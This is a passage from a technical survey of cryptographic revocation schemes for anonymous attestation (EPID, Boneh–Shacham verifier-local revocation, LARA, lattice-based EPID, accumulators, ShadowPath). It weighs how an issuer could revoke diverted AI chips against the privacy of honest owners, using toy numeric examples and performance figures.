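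A diverted AI chip with its key intact belongs in the same category, and self-checking would exclude it with little computation. But the method relies entirely on the chip being intact, and a forbidden buyer has physical possession of it. If he extracts the key, he can use any computer to sign a statement that the chip is not on the list. A revocation manager who knows only that a chip has been smuggled can't be sure it is still intact. It would be safer to require the proof, which takes two exponentiations per entry, than to rely on self-checking.

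### How the issuer's list disappeared

By 2009 Brickell and Li had dropped the issuer-based list. In an article for Intel's technology journal that year, they described EPID with only two revocation lists, one of extracted keys and one of signatures. They now regarded a stolen or resold device as still valid, so the only ground for revoking a device was that somebody had extracted its key.

Under that rule, the issuer no longer needs to exclude people who leave or lose their rights. But the two remaining lists do not cover the case where the issuer has neither a chip's key nor a signature made with it, and only suspects that somebody has extracted the key. According to the article, the issuer can probably never revoke a key that an attacker extracts and never uses, though such a key does no damage. An issuer that knew which chip the attacker had opened could have used the issuer-based list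 of 2007 to exclude the key before its first use, whereas with the two lists of 2009 it has to wait for at least one fraudulent signature and recognise it as fraudulent.

The 2010 version by Brickell and Li also changed the enrolment protocol. The chip now sends the issuer only h1^f · h2^y, instead of a value under a fixed base. Here h1 and h2 are public, and y is a random number that completely hides f. Even an issuer that keeps every enrolment message therefore has nothing it could later put on a revocation list.

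The idea of listing an enrolment record survived in another form. In their slides, Brickell and Li suggest using EPID for government identity cards. When the government issues a card, the card chooses a random base R, and the government records the pair (R, R^f). If the holder is later put on a watch list, the government adds this pair to the signature-based list, and the card can no longer prove that it is unlisted. The pair has the same form as part of a signature, so no separate list is needed. However, each card has its own base, so every entry requires as much work as a listed signature.

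The same slides weaken one argument against an opening authority, which is that EPID users can in principle find out that somebody is trying to trace or exclude them, because the list has to pass through their own device. According to the slides, a cardholder finds out only if the card notifies him, and a policy built into the card determines when it does so, perhaps subject to a maximum delay. A government that both writes that policy and keeps the watch list can therefore watch a person for as long as the policy allows before he finds out. However, the card responds only to lists that the revocation authority has signed.

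### The lists Intel deployed

EPID was a commercial product as well as a research scheme. Intel's white paper *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* reports that the company had issued more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials since 2008, and offers the technology to other chip and device makers. Jeudy and Sanders call revocation by signature the linchpin of the scheme, but according to Brickell and Li, the Trusted Computing Group included EPID in version 2.0 of the TPM without this kind of revocation.

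For developers, Intel published a software kit whose documentation describes revocation in practice. Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, from 2016, has no issuer-based list. It names four others, and the verifier consults them in a fixed order once it has confirmed that a member of the group made the signature:

1. The group list contains groups whose public key the issuer has withdrawn. If the signer's group is on it, the verifier stops.
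2. The private-key list contains extracted keys. If one of them made the signature, the verifier doesn't go on to the signature list.
3. The signature list works as in the papers, with one proof for each entry.
4. The verifier's own list contains pseudonyms that this particular verifier no longer trusts.

The issuer maintains the first three lists. Each list has a version number, so a verifier can tell whether it has the newest one.

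Group revocation excludes every chip in the group, including uncompromised ones, and Intel expected it to be rare. One good reason for it is the theft of the key the issuer uses to create members. The thief could produce unlimited valid member keys, too many to revoke by listing individual keys or signatures. Intel's other examples are a manufacturing defect, a serious flaw in the members' software, and a signature list so long that signing has become too slow.

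Intel also mentions a commercial reason for revoking a group, which applies even if every key in the group is safe: a subscriber terminates or violates its service agreement. A maker of AI chips could use group revocation against diversion by putting all the chips it sells to one customer in their own group and revoking the group if the customer resells them. With this grouping, every report from a chip would reveal which customer bought the chip. If thieves stole one chip and the maker revoked the group, the customer would also lose the use of all the others.

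The verifier's own list covers cases in which the evidence would not persuade the issuer. Intel's example is a service provider that receives a complaint about a customer. The provider may not want to serve that customer again, but it has no grounds for asking the issuer to revoke the device everywhere. According to Intel's glossary, this list works only if members sign with a basename, so all the provider's customers have to give up some privacy before it can block any of them.

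### Why entries move to the private-key list

Unlinkability protects honest chips, but it also makes the signature list longer than necessary. If a thief used a stolen key for fifty transactions before any of its signatures were listed, verifiers may report all fifty signatures. The issuer can't tell that they came from one key, so it may add fifty entries. In Intel's version, every chip in the group then has to give a proof for each of the fifty entries.

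If somebody later finds the key itself, the issuer can revoke the key instead of its signatures. Suppose the toy list contains (3, 2) and (2, 13), and the secret 7 turns up online. Both entries match this key, so the issuer puts 7 on the private-key list and deletes the two signatures. Honest chips then have two fewer proofs to make, though the verifier has one more key to test. When a verifier reports a new signature, the issuer first checks it against all the keys it already knows and leaves it off the signature list if one matches.

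Intel gives speed as the reason, since each entry on the signature list slows signing for all members. The move makes the chip owner's old signatures linkable, though the key is usually public by then.

Brickell and Li required in 2009 that revoking one member have minimal effect on the others. Private-key entries meet that requirement because honest chips never receive them, but signature entries do so only while there are few of them.

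### Who made the keys, and who kept copies

Whether an issuer could have traced chips or revoked diverted ones also depends on how the chips got their keys. Brickell and Li required that the issuer neither know the members' private keys nor keep a database of them. In the papers, blind enrolment like that used in DAA ensures this.

Intel's kit supported that route and one other. Intel says an issuer can either handle devices' requests to join a group or create the member keys itself, which Intel calls bulk provisioning. In bulk provisioning, a device maker orders complete private keys, including the secret f, and burns one into each device at the factory. Intel left the issuer's functions out of the kit and offered its own Key Generation Facility (iKGF) for the role. Intel's *If You Choose iKGF as Your Issuer* lists the member private keys and the revocation lists among the things that the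 issuer creates.

Bulk provisioning is simpler for a factory because the device needs no two-way exchange with the issuer. However, it meets the 2009 requirement only if the issuer destroys its copies of the secrets, which an owner cannot confirm. An issuer that had kept a table of serial numbers and secrets could take any signature, say (2, 13), try each secret until it found that 2^7 is 13, and look up the serial number listed with 7. It could thus identify signers as an opening authority can, and no user would find out.

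The issuer could also use the same table to revoke a diverted chip whose key nobody had extracted. It could look up the chip's serial number and put f on the private-key list without affecting honest chips. But it would have to give f to every verifier, and they could all then link the chip's past signatures.

### EPID in Intel's SGX processors

The best-documented use of EPID was in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of Intel processors that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. Intel writes that it built its attestation service around EPID to protect users' privacy, after noticing that few services allowed general attestation with TPMs.

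In SGX, an enclave on the processor, not Intel, generated each member's secret at random and obtained its credential through the blind enrolment described in the papers. The enclave then encrypted the finished key and sent it to Intel as a backup, in case the owner erased the machine's disk. Only the same enclave on the same processor could decrypt the backup, so Intel held a copy of each key but could not read it or put it on a revocation list.

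Intel calls an SGX report a quote. To get and check one, a service provider, such as a company that wanted to send a password to a customer's enclave, first learned the processor's group number. It used this number to fetch the group's signature list from Intel and passed the list to the processor, which produced a quote with the necessary proofs. The provider then sent the quote to Intel's attestation service, which checked it against the group, private-key and signature lists and returned a signed verdict.

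Intel's documentation for this service says that Intel generated all three lists. The 2007 design allowed the revocation manager to be independent of the issuer and to publish its evidence for others to check. In SGX, Intel made the processors, admitted them to groups, decided which to revoke and verified every quote, so a provider with evidence against a processor had to convince Intel to revoke it.

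Centralisation helped keep verifiers up to date. A provider could reuse an old signature list, but if Intel had issued a newer one, the service returned a version error and the provider had to fetch the new list.

The drawback was that Intel saw every quote. Providers had to register, and they identified themselves with a certificate whenever they connected, so Intel could see which company was attesting enclaves, when and how often. If the provider used unlinkable signatures, Intel couldn't tell which processor had signed. Each provider chose linkable or unlinkable signatures when it registered, and the service rejected quotes of the other kind. For linkable quotes, the service returned a pseudonym with its verdict. The provider could use the pseudonym to recognise a processor and refuse it in future without using Intel's revocation lists.

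The group number also revealed something about the processor. Sarangdhar (2014) writes in an Intel patent, *Enhanced privacy ID based platform attestation*, that EPID identifies a computer only as having a component, such as a chipset, from a particular technology generation. In SGX, the group number could reveal more, because a processor had to prove during enrolment that it was genuine and that its firmware was up to date, and the key it received reflected this. If Intel later found a flaw, the attestation service could report that the processor's group was out of date and refer the provider to the relevant security advisories. The provider could then tell which weaknesses might affect the machine without learning whose machine it was.

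An export-control office that knew only the serial number of a smuggled SGX processor could not have used these lists directly, because their entries were keys, signatures or whole groups. If the office could have shown Intel a signature that had certainly come from that processor, Intel could have listed the signature, and every other processor in the group would have had to prove that it had not made it. Without such a signature, Intel could have stopped the processor's reports only by listing its whole group, which would also have shut out every honest owner of a processor in that group.

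## Boneh and Shacham's scheme: revocation tokens checked by the verifier

Under EPID's 2007 design, an issuer could revoke a chip knowing only its serial number, but every honest chip then had to prove that it was not the revoked chip. Dan Boneh and Hovav Shacham's 2004 paper, *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation*, describes a scheme that can revoke a chip from the same information without giving honest chips extra work. Each group member has a revocation token, a value tied to its credential. The issuer revokes a member by publishing its token, and verifiers test each signature against the published tokens.

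Yue and colleagues trace verifier-local revocation to a simple mechanism that Brickell and others proposed in 2003, and credit Boneh and Shacham with the formal definitions. The lists of extracted keys used with Trusted Platform Modules are of this older kind.

### The test for a token

The scheme relies on a pairing, written e, which takes two group elements and multiplies their exponents. If g is a fixed public element, then

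e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(a·b)

Nobody can work out a from g^a, but with a pairing anyone can check whether two products of hidden exponents agree.

*Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps*, by Nakanishi and Funabiki, summarises how Boneh and Shacham use this. The issuer has a secret number γ and publishes g and g^γ. It gives each member a random number x and the value A = g^(1/(γ+x)). The pair (A, x) is the member's secret key, and A alone is the revocation token. Nobody can make a new valid pair without γ.

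To sign, the member takes two random group elements u and v, which the verifier also learns, and a secret random number r. It then computes

T1 = u^r · A and T2 = v^r

The factor u^r masks A. A zero-knowledge proof shows that T1 contains a valid credential and that the mask matches T2, so a revoked member can't evade the test with a malformed signature.

For each token on the list, which we can call A\*, the verifier checks whether

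e(T1 / A\*, v) = e(u, T2)

If A\* is the signer's own token, dividing by it leaves u^r and both sides equal e(u, v)^r, so the verifier rejects the signature. With any other token, part of the credential remains on the left and the two sides differ.

This toy example represents each group element by its exponent modulo 11, which nobody could read in a real system. Multiplying two elements adds their exponents, and pairing two elements multiplies their exponents. Suppose the issuer's secret is 3 and a chip has x = 5. The chip's token is 1/(3 + 5) = 1/8, which equals 7 modulo 11 because 7 × 8 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1. If the chip signs with u = 2, v = 3 and r = 4, then T1 is 2 × 4 + 7 = 15, which reduces to 4, and T2 is 3 × 4 = 12, which reduces to 1.

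The right-hand side of the test is 2 × 1 = 2. With the token 7, the left-hand side is (4 − 7) × 3 = −9, which is also 2 modulo 11, so the verifier recognises the chip. A second chip with x = 2 has the token 9. If only that token is on the list, the left-hand side is (4 − 9) × 3 = −15, which is 7 modulo 11. This doesn't equal 2, so the first chip's signature passes.

Boneh and Shacham say their signatures are as short as standard RSA signatures of comparable security. The right-hand side of the revocation test is the same for every token, so the verifier needs only one new pairing per token. *VLR Group Signatures* (Bringer and Patey, 2012) gives this as the usual amount of computation for such schemes. It also discusses a variant by Chen and Li that replaces the pairings with exponentiations, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of revoked members.

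### From a serial number to a token

A private-key list can include a chip only after somebody has obtained its key. A token list doesn't have this limitation, because the issuer computed A when it admitted the chip and can record it next to the serial number. To revoke a chip, the issuer only has to look up its serial number and publish the token.

The token doesn't let anyone sign in the chip's name, because signing also requires x. Like an entry on EPID's issuer-based list, it lets verifiers reject signatures made with any copy of the key.

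Verifiers have to trust whoever publishes the list. Anyone can check that a leaked DAA key was once valid, but almost any group element could be somebody's token, and a verifier without x can't check whether it is. The issuer therefore has to sign the list, as it would sign a list of certificate serial numbers.

A verifier that has only a suspicious signature also depends on the issuer, because it can't derive a token from the signature. It has to send the signature to the issuer, which tests it against each token in its register until one matches. EPID's signature-based list avoids this step by letting an authority revoke the signer without identifying it.

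### The load on verifiers

Suppose a verifier has a list of 1,000 tokens and receives 100 reports a second, the rate from 10,000 accelerators that each attest every 100 seconds. The verifier must test each honest report against every token, which takes 100,000 tests a second. If one processor core computes 1,000 pairings a second, the revocation check alone occupies 100 cores. That is expensive but feasible for a large operator, and the work is easy to divide because the tests are independent.

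The chips never receive the revocation list, and their signatures take the same time and have the same length however many tokens it contains. By contrast, 1,000 entries on EPID's signature-based list could add nearly ten seconds to every report, even in the faster 2010 version.

Token lists still have to be fairly short. Sanders gives the example of an anonymous travel pass in *Improving Revocation for Group Signature with Redactable Signature*. An operator that listed a token for every lapsed subscription would soon have millions of entries, so he considers the method suitable only for exceptional events such as a lost or stolen phone.

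Some later schemes check a signature in constant time, or at least in time that grows more slowly than the revocation list. According to Yue and colleagues, these schemes do this by putting linkable parts into the signatures, which gives up some of the privacy the tokens were supposed to preserve.

### Who can trace a chip

Publishing a token lets anyone identify every signature the chip has ever made. If the chip in the toy example signs again with u = 5, v = 2 and r = 4, it sends T1 = 5 and T2 = 8. Anyone with the token 7 can compute (5 − 7) × 2 = −4 and 5 × 8 = 40, see that both leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, and conclude that the same chip made this signature and the earlier one. The same check works on reports signed years before the revocation.

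Nakanishi and Funabiki accept that this can be useful for tracing a wrongdoer, but call it undesirable in most cases. Like publishing a DAA key, it also harms people who have done nothing wrong, such as members who leave the group voluntarily. A diverted chip may have made months of reports for a lawful first owner, and publishing its token to stop the smuggler would let every verifier link those reports too.

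The issuer can identify the chip behind any report without publishing anything. It holds every token, so it can test the report against each one and look up the serial number of the chip that matches. With a million chips, this takes at most a million pairings, or about 17 minutes on one core if each takes a millisecond. If the issuer already suspects a particular chip, it needs only one test per report. The chip takes no part in the calculation, and its owner cannot detect it.

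This is very close to the opening authority that Brickell and Li rejected. The issuer still needs the reports, but verifiers may share them, or the issuer may run the verification service itself, as Intel did for SGX.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than the usual one. Kitagawa, Sakai and colleagues (2021), in *Fully Anonymous Group Signature with Verifier-Local Revocation*, note that all earlier schemes of this kind achieve only "selfless anonymity". Sanders explains that this protects a member only as long as its secret key doesn't leak, because the tokens can usually be computed from the key. A thief who extracts a chip's key can therefore identify the chip's old reports as well as forge new ones. Kitagawa and colleagues construct the first scheme of this type with full anonymity, the standard guarantee. This prevents the thief from identifying old reports, but an issuer that keeps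 the tokens can still do so.

Boneh and Shacham's scheme therefore keeps a chip anonymous only towards parties who lack its token. A cloud customer without any tokens learns only that a genuine chip signed the report, and can't link it to the next one. An operator can thus hide the size of its fleet from customers, but not from the chip's maker or from a government that can order the maker to hand over the register. A leak of the register would be worse, since it would expose the past reports of every chip at once.

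### Tokens that change with time

Nakanishi and Funabiki's 2005 remedy gives each member a different token for each time interval. Their scheme has backward unlinkability, which means that signatures a member made before being revoked remain anonymous afterwards.

The public key contains an extra random element h_j for each interval j. A member with the secret number x has the token h_j^x in that interval. When it signs, it picks a random δ and includes

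T3 = e(g^x, h_j)^δ and T4 = g^δ

The verifier tests whether T3 = e(T4, B) for each token B on the current list. If B is the signer's token, h_j^x, both sides equal e(g, h_j)^(x·δ).

In the toy example, let x = 5, and let the elements for Monday and Tuesday be 4 and 6. The chip's tokens are 5 × 4 = 20, or 9, for Monday and 5 × 6 = 30, or 8, for Tuesday. On Monday it signs with δ = 2 and sends T3 = 5 × 4 × 2 = 40, or 7, and T4 = 2. If the issuer revokes it from Tuesday and publishes 8, a verifier who tries this token on Monday's signature gets 2 × 8 = 16, or 5, which doesn't match 7. The verifier would need Monday's token to recognise the signature, and nobody can compute it from Tuesday's when the numbers are of realistic size.

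A signature is 362 bytes long. Checking it takes two pairings plus one for each listed token, not counting a few pairings that the verifier can compute in advance. Chips still don't need the list, but they need to know the current interval.

The issuer has to publish a new token for every revoked chip in every interval. With daily intervals over three years, a chip revoked on the first day would need 1,095 tokens. Nakanishi and Funabiki reduce this number by grouping the intervals into blocks and publishing one token per block. With 34-day blocks, the same chip would need 33 tokens, but each signature would be about 190 bytes longer and the chip would have to compute six more exponentiations to produce it.

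Revocation takes effect only at the start of an interval. If intervals last a day, publishing a token at noon would expose the reports the chip had made that morning. Waiting until midnight protects those reports but lets a thief keep using a stolen key for the rest of the day. Once the issuer publishes the token, verifiers can link everything the revoked chip signs in the interval the token covers. The scheme can also exclude a member for particular intervals only, which might suit a chip whose licence has been suspended.

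The issuer remains as powerful as before. Nakanishi and Funabiki assume a trusted manager that generates every member's secret key and can therefore compute the token for any interval, including past ones. Owners have to trust the manager not to trace them or use their keys to forge reports.

Shepherd and colleagues describe a related scheme for smart cards, in which an authority recomputes the whole revocation list for each time interval, often called an epoch. A compressed list of about two million revoked credentials takes only 4 to 8 megabytes, so storage is hardly an obstacle. However, somebody has to produce and distribute a new list every epoch.

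### An issuer that can trace but not forge

Sanders's 2021 scheme prevents the issuer from forging signatures. Each member chooses its own secret number s at enrolment and sends the issuer only values from which nobody can recover s. The issuer signs a row of entries, one for each time period. An entry is s if the member may sign in that period and 0 otherwise. To sign a report, the member shows the signed row with the entries for all other periods hidden, and proves that it knows the current entry and that this entry isn't 0.

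A lapsed subscription therefore needs no token. The issuer publishes tokens only for members it has to exclude early, which keeps the list short. It derives each token from its own secret and the value it stored when the member enrolled. Each token works for only one period, so signatures from earlier and later periods stay anonymous, and a member can return after a suspension without exposing its activity in those periods.

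Revoking a chip removes its anonymity for the whole period, including the part before the revocation. If periods last a day, a chip attests once a minute, and the issuer revokes it at noon, anyone with the day's token can link the 720 reports from that morning. Hourly periods would reduce this to at most 60 reports, but the public key would be about 24 times as long because it contains elements for every period.

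The issuer can still identify who made any signature by searching its register, and Sanders deliberately includes this opening procedure. Jeudy and Sanders later list it among the weaknesses of epoch-limited tokens, writing that "the authority can still passively trace every user". Owners must therefore still trust the issuer not to trace them, although they no longer have to trust it not to frame them.

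### Checking the list before signing

If signers never receive the revocation list, a revoked chip may keep signing with no indication that verifiers can now link its reports. A dishonest verifier could accept the reports to avoid arousing suspicion. Revocation auditability means that a user can check its own revocation status before disclosing anything. EPID has this property because a listed chip can find its own entry and stop signing.

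A chip could do the same with tokens by computing its own and looking for it on the list. But a verifier might show it a list from before its revocation, collect the signature and then test that signature against the current list. Time stamps help only if the chip and the verifier agree on the time.

Correia, Santos and Rodrigues (2025), in *LARA*, solve this without relying on synchronised clocks. Their system uses no group signatures. Instead, an authority gives each client a stock of pseudonyms, each with its own key pair and certificate, and the client uses each pseudonym once. Authentication then works as follows:

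1. The authority publishes a signed revocation list that contains a random number, called the seed. For every revoked pseudonym, it signs the seed with that pseudonym's private key and puts a hash of the result on the list.
2. The client gets the list from the verifier and checks the authority's signature.
3. The client signs the seed with the key of an unused pseudonym. If the hash of the result is on the list, it stops and sends nothing.
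4. Otherwise it sends the result with the pseudonym's certificate, and the verifier checks both against the same list.

Every list has a different seed, so a verifier can't test a response made for an old list against a newer one. Revocation takes effect as soon as a verifier has the new list. Because there are no time periods, there is no interval in which a revoked client's earlier signatures become linkable.

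The client again has to do a little work. In the fastest of three versions, it receives less than a kilobyte of the list, and the check takes about 2 milliseconds regardless of the list's length. The simplest version sends the whole list, and took about 17 seconds when the list was 1.25 gigabytes.

The authority does most of the computation, because it has to list every pseudonym of every revoked client. Correia and colleagues tested up to 50,000 pseudonyms per client, slightly fewer than a chip would use in a year if it attested every ten minutes. Building a list from scratch took more than 1,000 seconds when 1,000 clients with 50,000 pseudonyms each had been revoked, though the authority can prepare most of the next list in advance.

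The authority also generates and keeps the pseudonyms' private keys, so it can recognise any client and sign in that client's name. Correia and colleagues assume that it doesn't collude with verifiers. Where that is doubtful, they suggest splitting its role between a body that knows clients' identities and another that issues pseudonyms, as an earlier system called Nymble does. For AI chips, the maker could keep the serial numbers while another organisation held the pseudonym keys. Neither could then trace a chip alone, but they would have to cooperate to revoke one by its serial number.

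## EPID schemes since 2019: hostile revocation lists and the size of proofs

Unlike a published token, an entry on EPID's signature-based revocation list doesn't let anyone trace a chip. But owners still have to trust whoever runs the list. To prove that it didn't make a listed signature, a chip has to combine its secret key with numbers someone else supplied, and badly chosen numbers can expose the key.

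Brickell and Li's 2007 security model assumes that an honest manager checks each signature before listing part of it. Olivier Sanders and Jacques Traoré dropped this assumption in *EPID with Malicious Revocation* (2021) and let the attacker write any list. Jeudy and Sanders, who adopt that model, argue that a trusted manager goes against the decentralised spirit of EPID, in which a service that catches a misbehaving chip should be able to put the signature on its own list without asking anyone. However, the list contains only fragments of signatures, so a chip can't tell whether an entry came from a real signature. Listing whole signatures would solve this in theory, but the chip would have to verify all of them every time it signed.

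### What a bad entry can reveal

The toy example modulo 23 shows the danger. Proper bases such as 3 have eleven different powers, but 22 has only two. Its odd powers are 22 and its even powers are 1, because 22^2 is 484, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

Suppose a hostile verifier lists an entry with the base 22. The chip with f = 7 picks x = 3 and computes U = 22^3 = 22, then W = 22^7 = 22. If f were even, W would be 1, so the verifier learns that f is odd. Other bases with few distinct powers could reveal the remainder of f after division by 3, 5 or 7, and the verifier could combine these remainders.

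The chip can check each base before using it by raising it to the power 11. A proper base gives 1, whereas 22 gives 22. This check adds one exponentiation per entry. A defence that needs less computation is to list a short random string instead of a base and have the chip hash it to obtain the base, so that nobody can choose the base freely. Jeudy and Sanders derive the corresponding part of their entries this way.

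### Testing whether a particular chip is answering

A verifier can also misuse a revocation list whose entries are all genuine. Suppose a customer rents accelerators from one cloud company and suspects that a second company is reselling the same machines. The customer puts the signature from one of the first company's anonymous reports on a revocation list, then asks a machine at the second company to attest against it. If the machine passes the check, it didn't make the earlier report, but if it refuses or fails, it probably did.

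The customer could list 1,000 old reports at once. If the machine refuses, the customer can find the matching report in about ten more attempts by repeatedly halving the list.

Sanders and Traoré's definition of anonymity, as Jeudy and Sanders restate it, doesn't cover this attack. The attacker can request signatures against any list, but each signature comes from a random chip that the list doesn't revoke, whereas a real verifier often knows which machine it has contacted. The definition therefore guarantees anonymity only among chips that are not on the list.

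The chip can detect this kind of probing because it can find its own entry in the list, but it can't distinguish a probe from a real revocation. It could reject any list that a recognised authority hasn't signed. That would stop customers from probing, but the authority still could, and services could no longer keep their own lists.

### Revoking an honest chip with a forged fragment

If nobody checks the entries on a revocation list, an attacker can shut out an honest chip by forging only part of a signature in its name.

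With the classical pairs, an attacker can easily forge a pair that revokes a chip. Suppose the chip with f = 5 signs under the base 2 and sends K = 2^5, which is 9 modulo 23. An attacker who sees (2, 9) can cube both numbers to get (8, 16). Since 8^5 is also 16 modulo 23, the new pair revokes the same chip, although the chip never produced it. An honest manager would reject the pair because no valid signature contains it. If the base had to come from a hashed string, the attacker would also need a string that hashes to 8.

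According to Jeudy and Sanders, Liqun Chen and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 and called the missing property non-frameability. A scheme has this property if nobody can produce a valid signature that, when listed, would revoke an honest chip that didn't sign it. The property is useful only if the verifier is honest, because a hostile verifier can revoke a chip by listing one of its genuine signatures.

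An attacker who has the chip's key can frame it much more directly, by signing bogus messages in its name. In *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, Faonio, Fiore and colleagues consider a chip with a hidden flaw or back door that leaks its key to outsiders through the supposedly random numbers in its signatures. They add a sanitiser, a separate device that changes the random part of each signature before it leaves the owner's network. The sanitiser also helps choose the chip's secret at enrolment and checks that the chip keeps using it. It holds no secrets itself, so a company could run it on its firewall.

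Despite its added protection, Faonio and colleagues' scheme produces shorter signatures than EPID when the revocation list has seven or more entries. With n entries, a signature contains 28 + 2n group elements, compared with 8 + 5n in EPID.

### Proofs that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could work back from K = B^f to f and so extract a chip's key from any classical EPID signature. It could also link stored signatures, including those made decades earlier. Designers have therefore looked for versions based on other problems, but their proofs of non-revocation are much larger. Jeudy and Sanders compare the main schemes:

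| Year and basis | Signature size | Entries on the list | Time to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, hash functions and block ciphers | About 200 MB | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2019, lattices | About 850 MB | 1,000 | Hundreds of seconds |
| 2024, hash functions (Chen and colleagues) | 11.8 MB | 1,000 | Close to 90 seconds |
| 2026, lattices (Jeudy and Sanders) | About 170 KB | 10 | Not implemented |
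| 2026, lattices (Jeudy and Sanders) | About 5.3 MB | 1,000 | Not implemented |

The hash-based scheme of 2019 also has a version with signatures of about 5 MB, but in that version every chip has to enrol again whenever a new one joins. Jeudy and Sanders point out that an issuer renewing the whole group this often could revoke chips by leaving them out, without needing a revocation list.

The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the newest scheme, where signature sizes were calculated from formulas and implementation was left for later. According to the paper, the scheme should be faster than the hash-based ones because others have shown that its components are efficient. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the speed of a complete system, let alone one running on the small security processor inside a chip.

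### How the verifier rebuilds the entries

The lattice schemes hide a chip's secret s by adding a small random error. Each signature contains a tag, which is the remainder when a·s + e is divided by a large number p, where a is public and e is the error. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows how to recover s from the tag, even with a quantum computer.

In the 2019 lattice scheme, a chip disguises each listed tag with secret random numbers and sends three long values per entry. It then proves in zero knowledge that it computed these values correctly, so the proof grows with the list.

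Jeudy and Sanders make the disguise public, which lets the verifier rebuild most of these values itself. In a toy example with p = 10,007, suppose a chip with the secret 3 once signed with a = 1,700 and an error of 1. Its tag was 3 × 1,700 + 1 = 5,101, and a verifier has put it on the list. When the chip signs again, the following happens:

1. The chip makes a fresh key pair for Falcon, a lattice signature scheme. If the public half is 120 and the new error is 1, it sends t = 120 × 3 + 1 = 361.
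2. A hash of the new signature's public data and the list entry gives a multiplier, say 2. The verifier can compute 2 × 1,700 = 3,400 and 2 × 5,101 = 10,202, which leaves 195.
3. With the private half of its Falcon key, the chip finds two small numbers, 40 and 28, such that 40 + 28 × 120 = 3,400. It sends only the 28.
4. The verifier computes 28 × 361 = 10,108, which leaves 101. This differs from 195 by only 94, so the verifier concludes that the same secret produced both signatures and rejects the new one.

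A chip with the secret 5 would send t = 601. The verifier would get 28 × 601 = 16,828, which leaves 6,821. This is far from 195, so the chip would pass.

In the real scheme, each of these numbers is a long polynomial, and only the holder of the private Falcon key can find the small solutions. The chip can't save space by sending that key instead, because the verifier could use it to uncover s.

The zero-knowledge proof covers only the chip's membership and a few values such as t, however long the revocation list is. The proof and the other fixed parts of the signature take about 118 KB together. Each entry on the list adds a polynomial of about 5.3 KB, so the signature still grows linearly with the list. It reaches about 53 MB at 10,000 entries and about 533 MB at 100,000.

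### A hostile entry against the lattice scheme

Making the disguise public creates a new danger. Suppose the chip with the secret 3 is honest, and an attacker adds 2,000 to its old tag, listing 7,101 instead of 5,101. Doubling this entry leaves 4,195, which is far from 101, so the chip appears to be unlisted and its signature passes.

But the attacker knows that the extra 2,000 shifted the result by 4,000. Correcting for this leaves a difference of −94, which must equal 28 times the new error, minus 40 times the secret, minus 2 times the old error. If the errors can only be −1, 0 or 1, the only solution is that both errors are 1 and the secret is 3.

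To prevent this, the chip must never sign against a list that reuses the value a from one of its own signatures. Jeudy and Sanders therefore add another value, c, to each signature. The chip computes c from a random seed and its secret, then hashes the seed and c to get a. To reuse a, an attacker must copy both the seed and c into the hostile entry. The chip can then recompute c from the seed, recognise that the entry was copied from one of its own signatures, and refuse to sign.

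Another member of the group could misuse this check by copying an honest chip's seed and c into its own signature, then misbehaving until a verifier put that signature on the revocation list. The honest chip would find its own c on the list and refuse to sign. The scheme therefore requires every signer to prove that c comes from its own secret. Jeudy and Sanders show that framing an honest chip would require breaking this proof or solving a standard lattice problem. They say theirs is the only post-quantum scheme proven secure against hostile lists.

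The scheme can also revoke a diverted chip. Jeudy and Sanders note that the issuer could collect the values needed for revocation when chips enrol and later put them on a central list. The issuer could then get from a chip's serial number to its entry, much as with Brickell and Li's issuer-based list of 2007.

### Accumulators

An accumulator avoids the list by compressing all permitted members into one public number. Each member keeps a second number, called a witness, and proves in zero knowledge that it matches the public number. The proof stays the same length however many members an authority has removed. The best-known version for anonymous credentials is Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2002 method, which Brickell and Li compared with EPID.

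Suppose the modulus is 55 and two chips have the numbers 3 and 19. The authority publishes 4^(3 × 19) mod 55, which is 49. The first chip's witness is 4^19 mod 55, which is 14. It is valid because 14^3 mod 55 is also 49.

To revoke the second chip, the authority takes the 19 out of the exponent and publishes the remainder of 4^3, which is 9. The first chip's old witness, 14, no longer fits. But since 3 × (−6) + 19 × 1 = 1, the chip can multiply 14 by 9^(−6) to get a new witness, 4, which fits because 4^3 leaves 9. The revoked chip can't do the same, because its own number is 19 and multiples of 19 can't add up to 1. In a real system, only someone who knows the factors of the modulus can remove a number from the exponent.

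The drawback is that every honest chip has to process the revocations before it can attest again. A chip that has missed some can ask the authority for a new witness, but the authority may then learn that the chip is about to attest. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) notes that the privacy of accumulator schemes depends on how members obtain their updates. It lists one scheme, ALLOSAUR, that hides the request and transfers less data than one would expect from the number of changes.

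Accumulators also need a central party to update them. As Jeudy and Sanders explain, revoking a member requires information such as its certificate identifier, which a service holding only an anonymous signature doesn't have. This matters less for smuggled chips, because investigators usually start with a serial number. If the issuer recorded which accumulator number belongs to which chip, it could look up the smuggled chip's number and remove it.

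### Succinct proofs over a list

Another approach keeps the list but uses a succinct proof, a zero-knowledge proof that stays short even when the statement involves a lot of data. SNARKBlock (2022) applies such proofs to blocklists of anonymous users. ShadowPath uses them for digital credentials on phones and reports detailed measurements.

In ShadowPath, the issuer keeps a register with 2^50 positions, almost all of them empty. Each credential has one secret position, and the issuer revokes the credential by storing a fingerprint there. A tree of hashes condenses the register into a single value, the root. To show that a credential hasn't been revoked, its holder proves that the credential's position is empty, or contains a different fingerprint, in the register with this root. The proof hides the position and the 50 hashes that connect it to the root.

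On an Apple M2 Pro computer, Herbke and colleagues generated such a proof in 371.6 milliseconds and verified it in 3.70 milliseconds. The proof is 388 bytes long however many credentials the issuer has revoked. A version with five levels instead of 50 was slower because each level required more computation. It took 2.11 seconds on the same computer and about three seconds on two recent phones.

The holder also needs an up-to-date copy of the register. An update with a batch of 100 revocations takes about 7 KB, and the 50-level version processed one in about a quarter of a second. A holder without a copy has to download the whole register and rebuild the tree, which took 43.75 MB of data and 23 seconds of computation for 10,000 revocations.

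The same root applies to every holder, so a verifier can't easily use a list made to test one chip. However, an issuer might show different roots to different people. Herbke and colleagues suggest publishing the roots in a transparency log but haven't evaluated that proposal.

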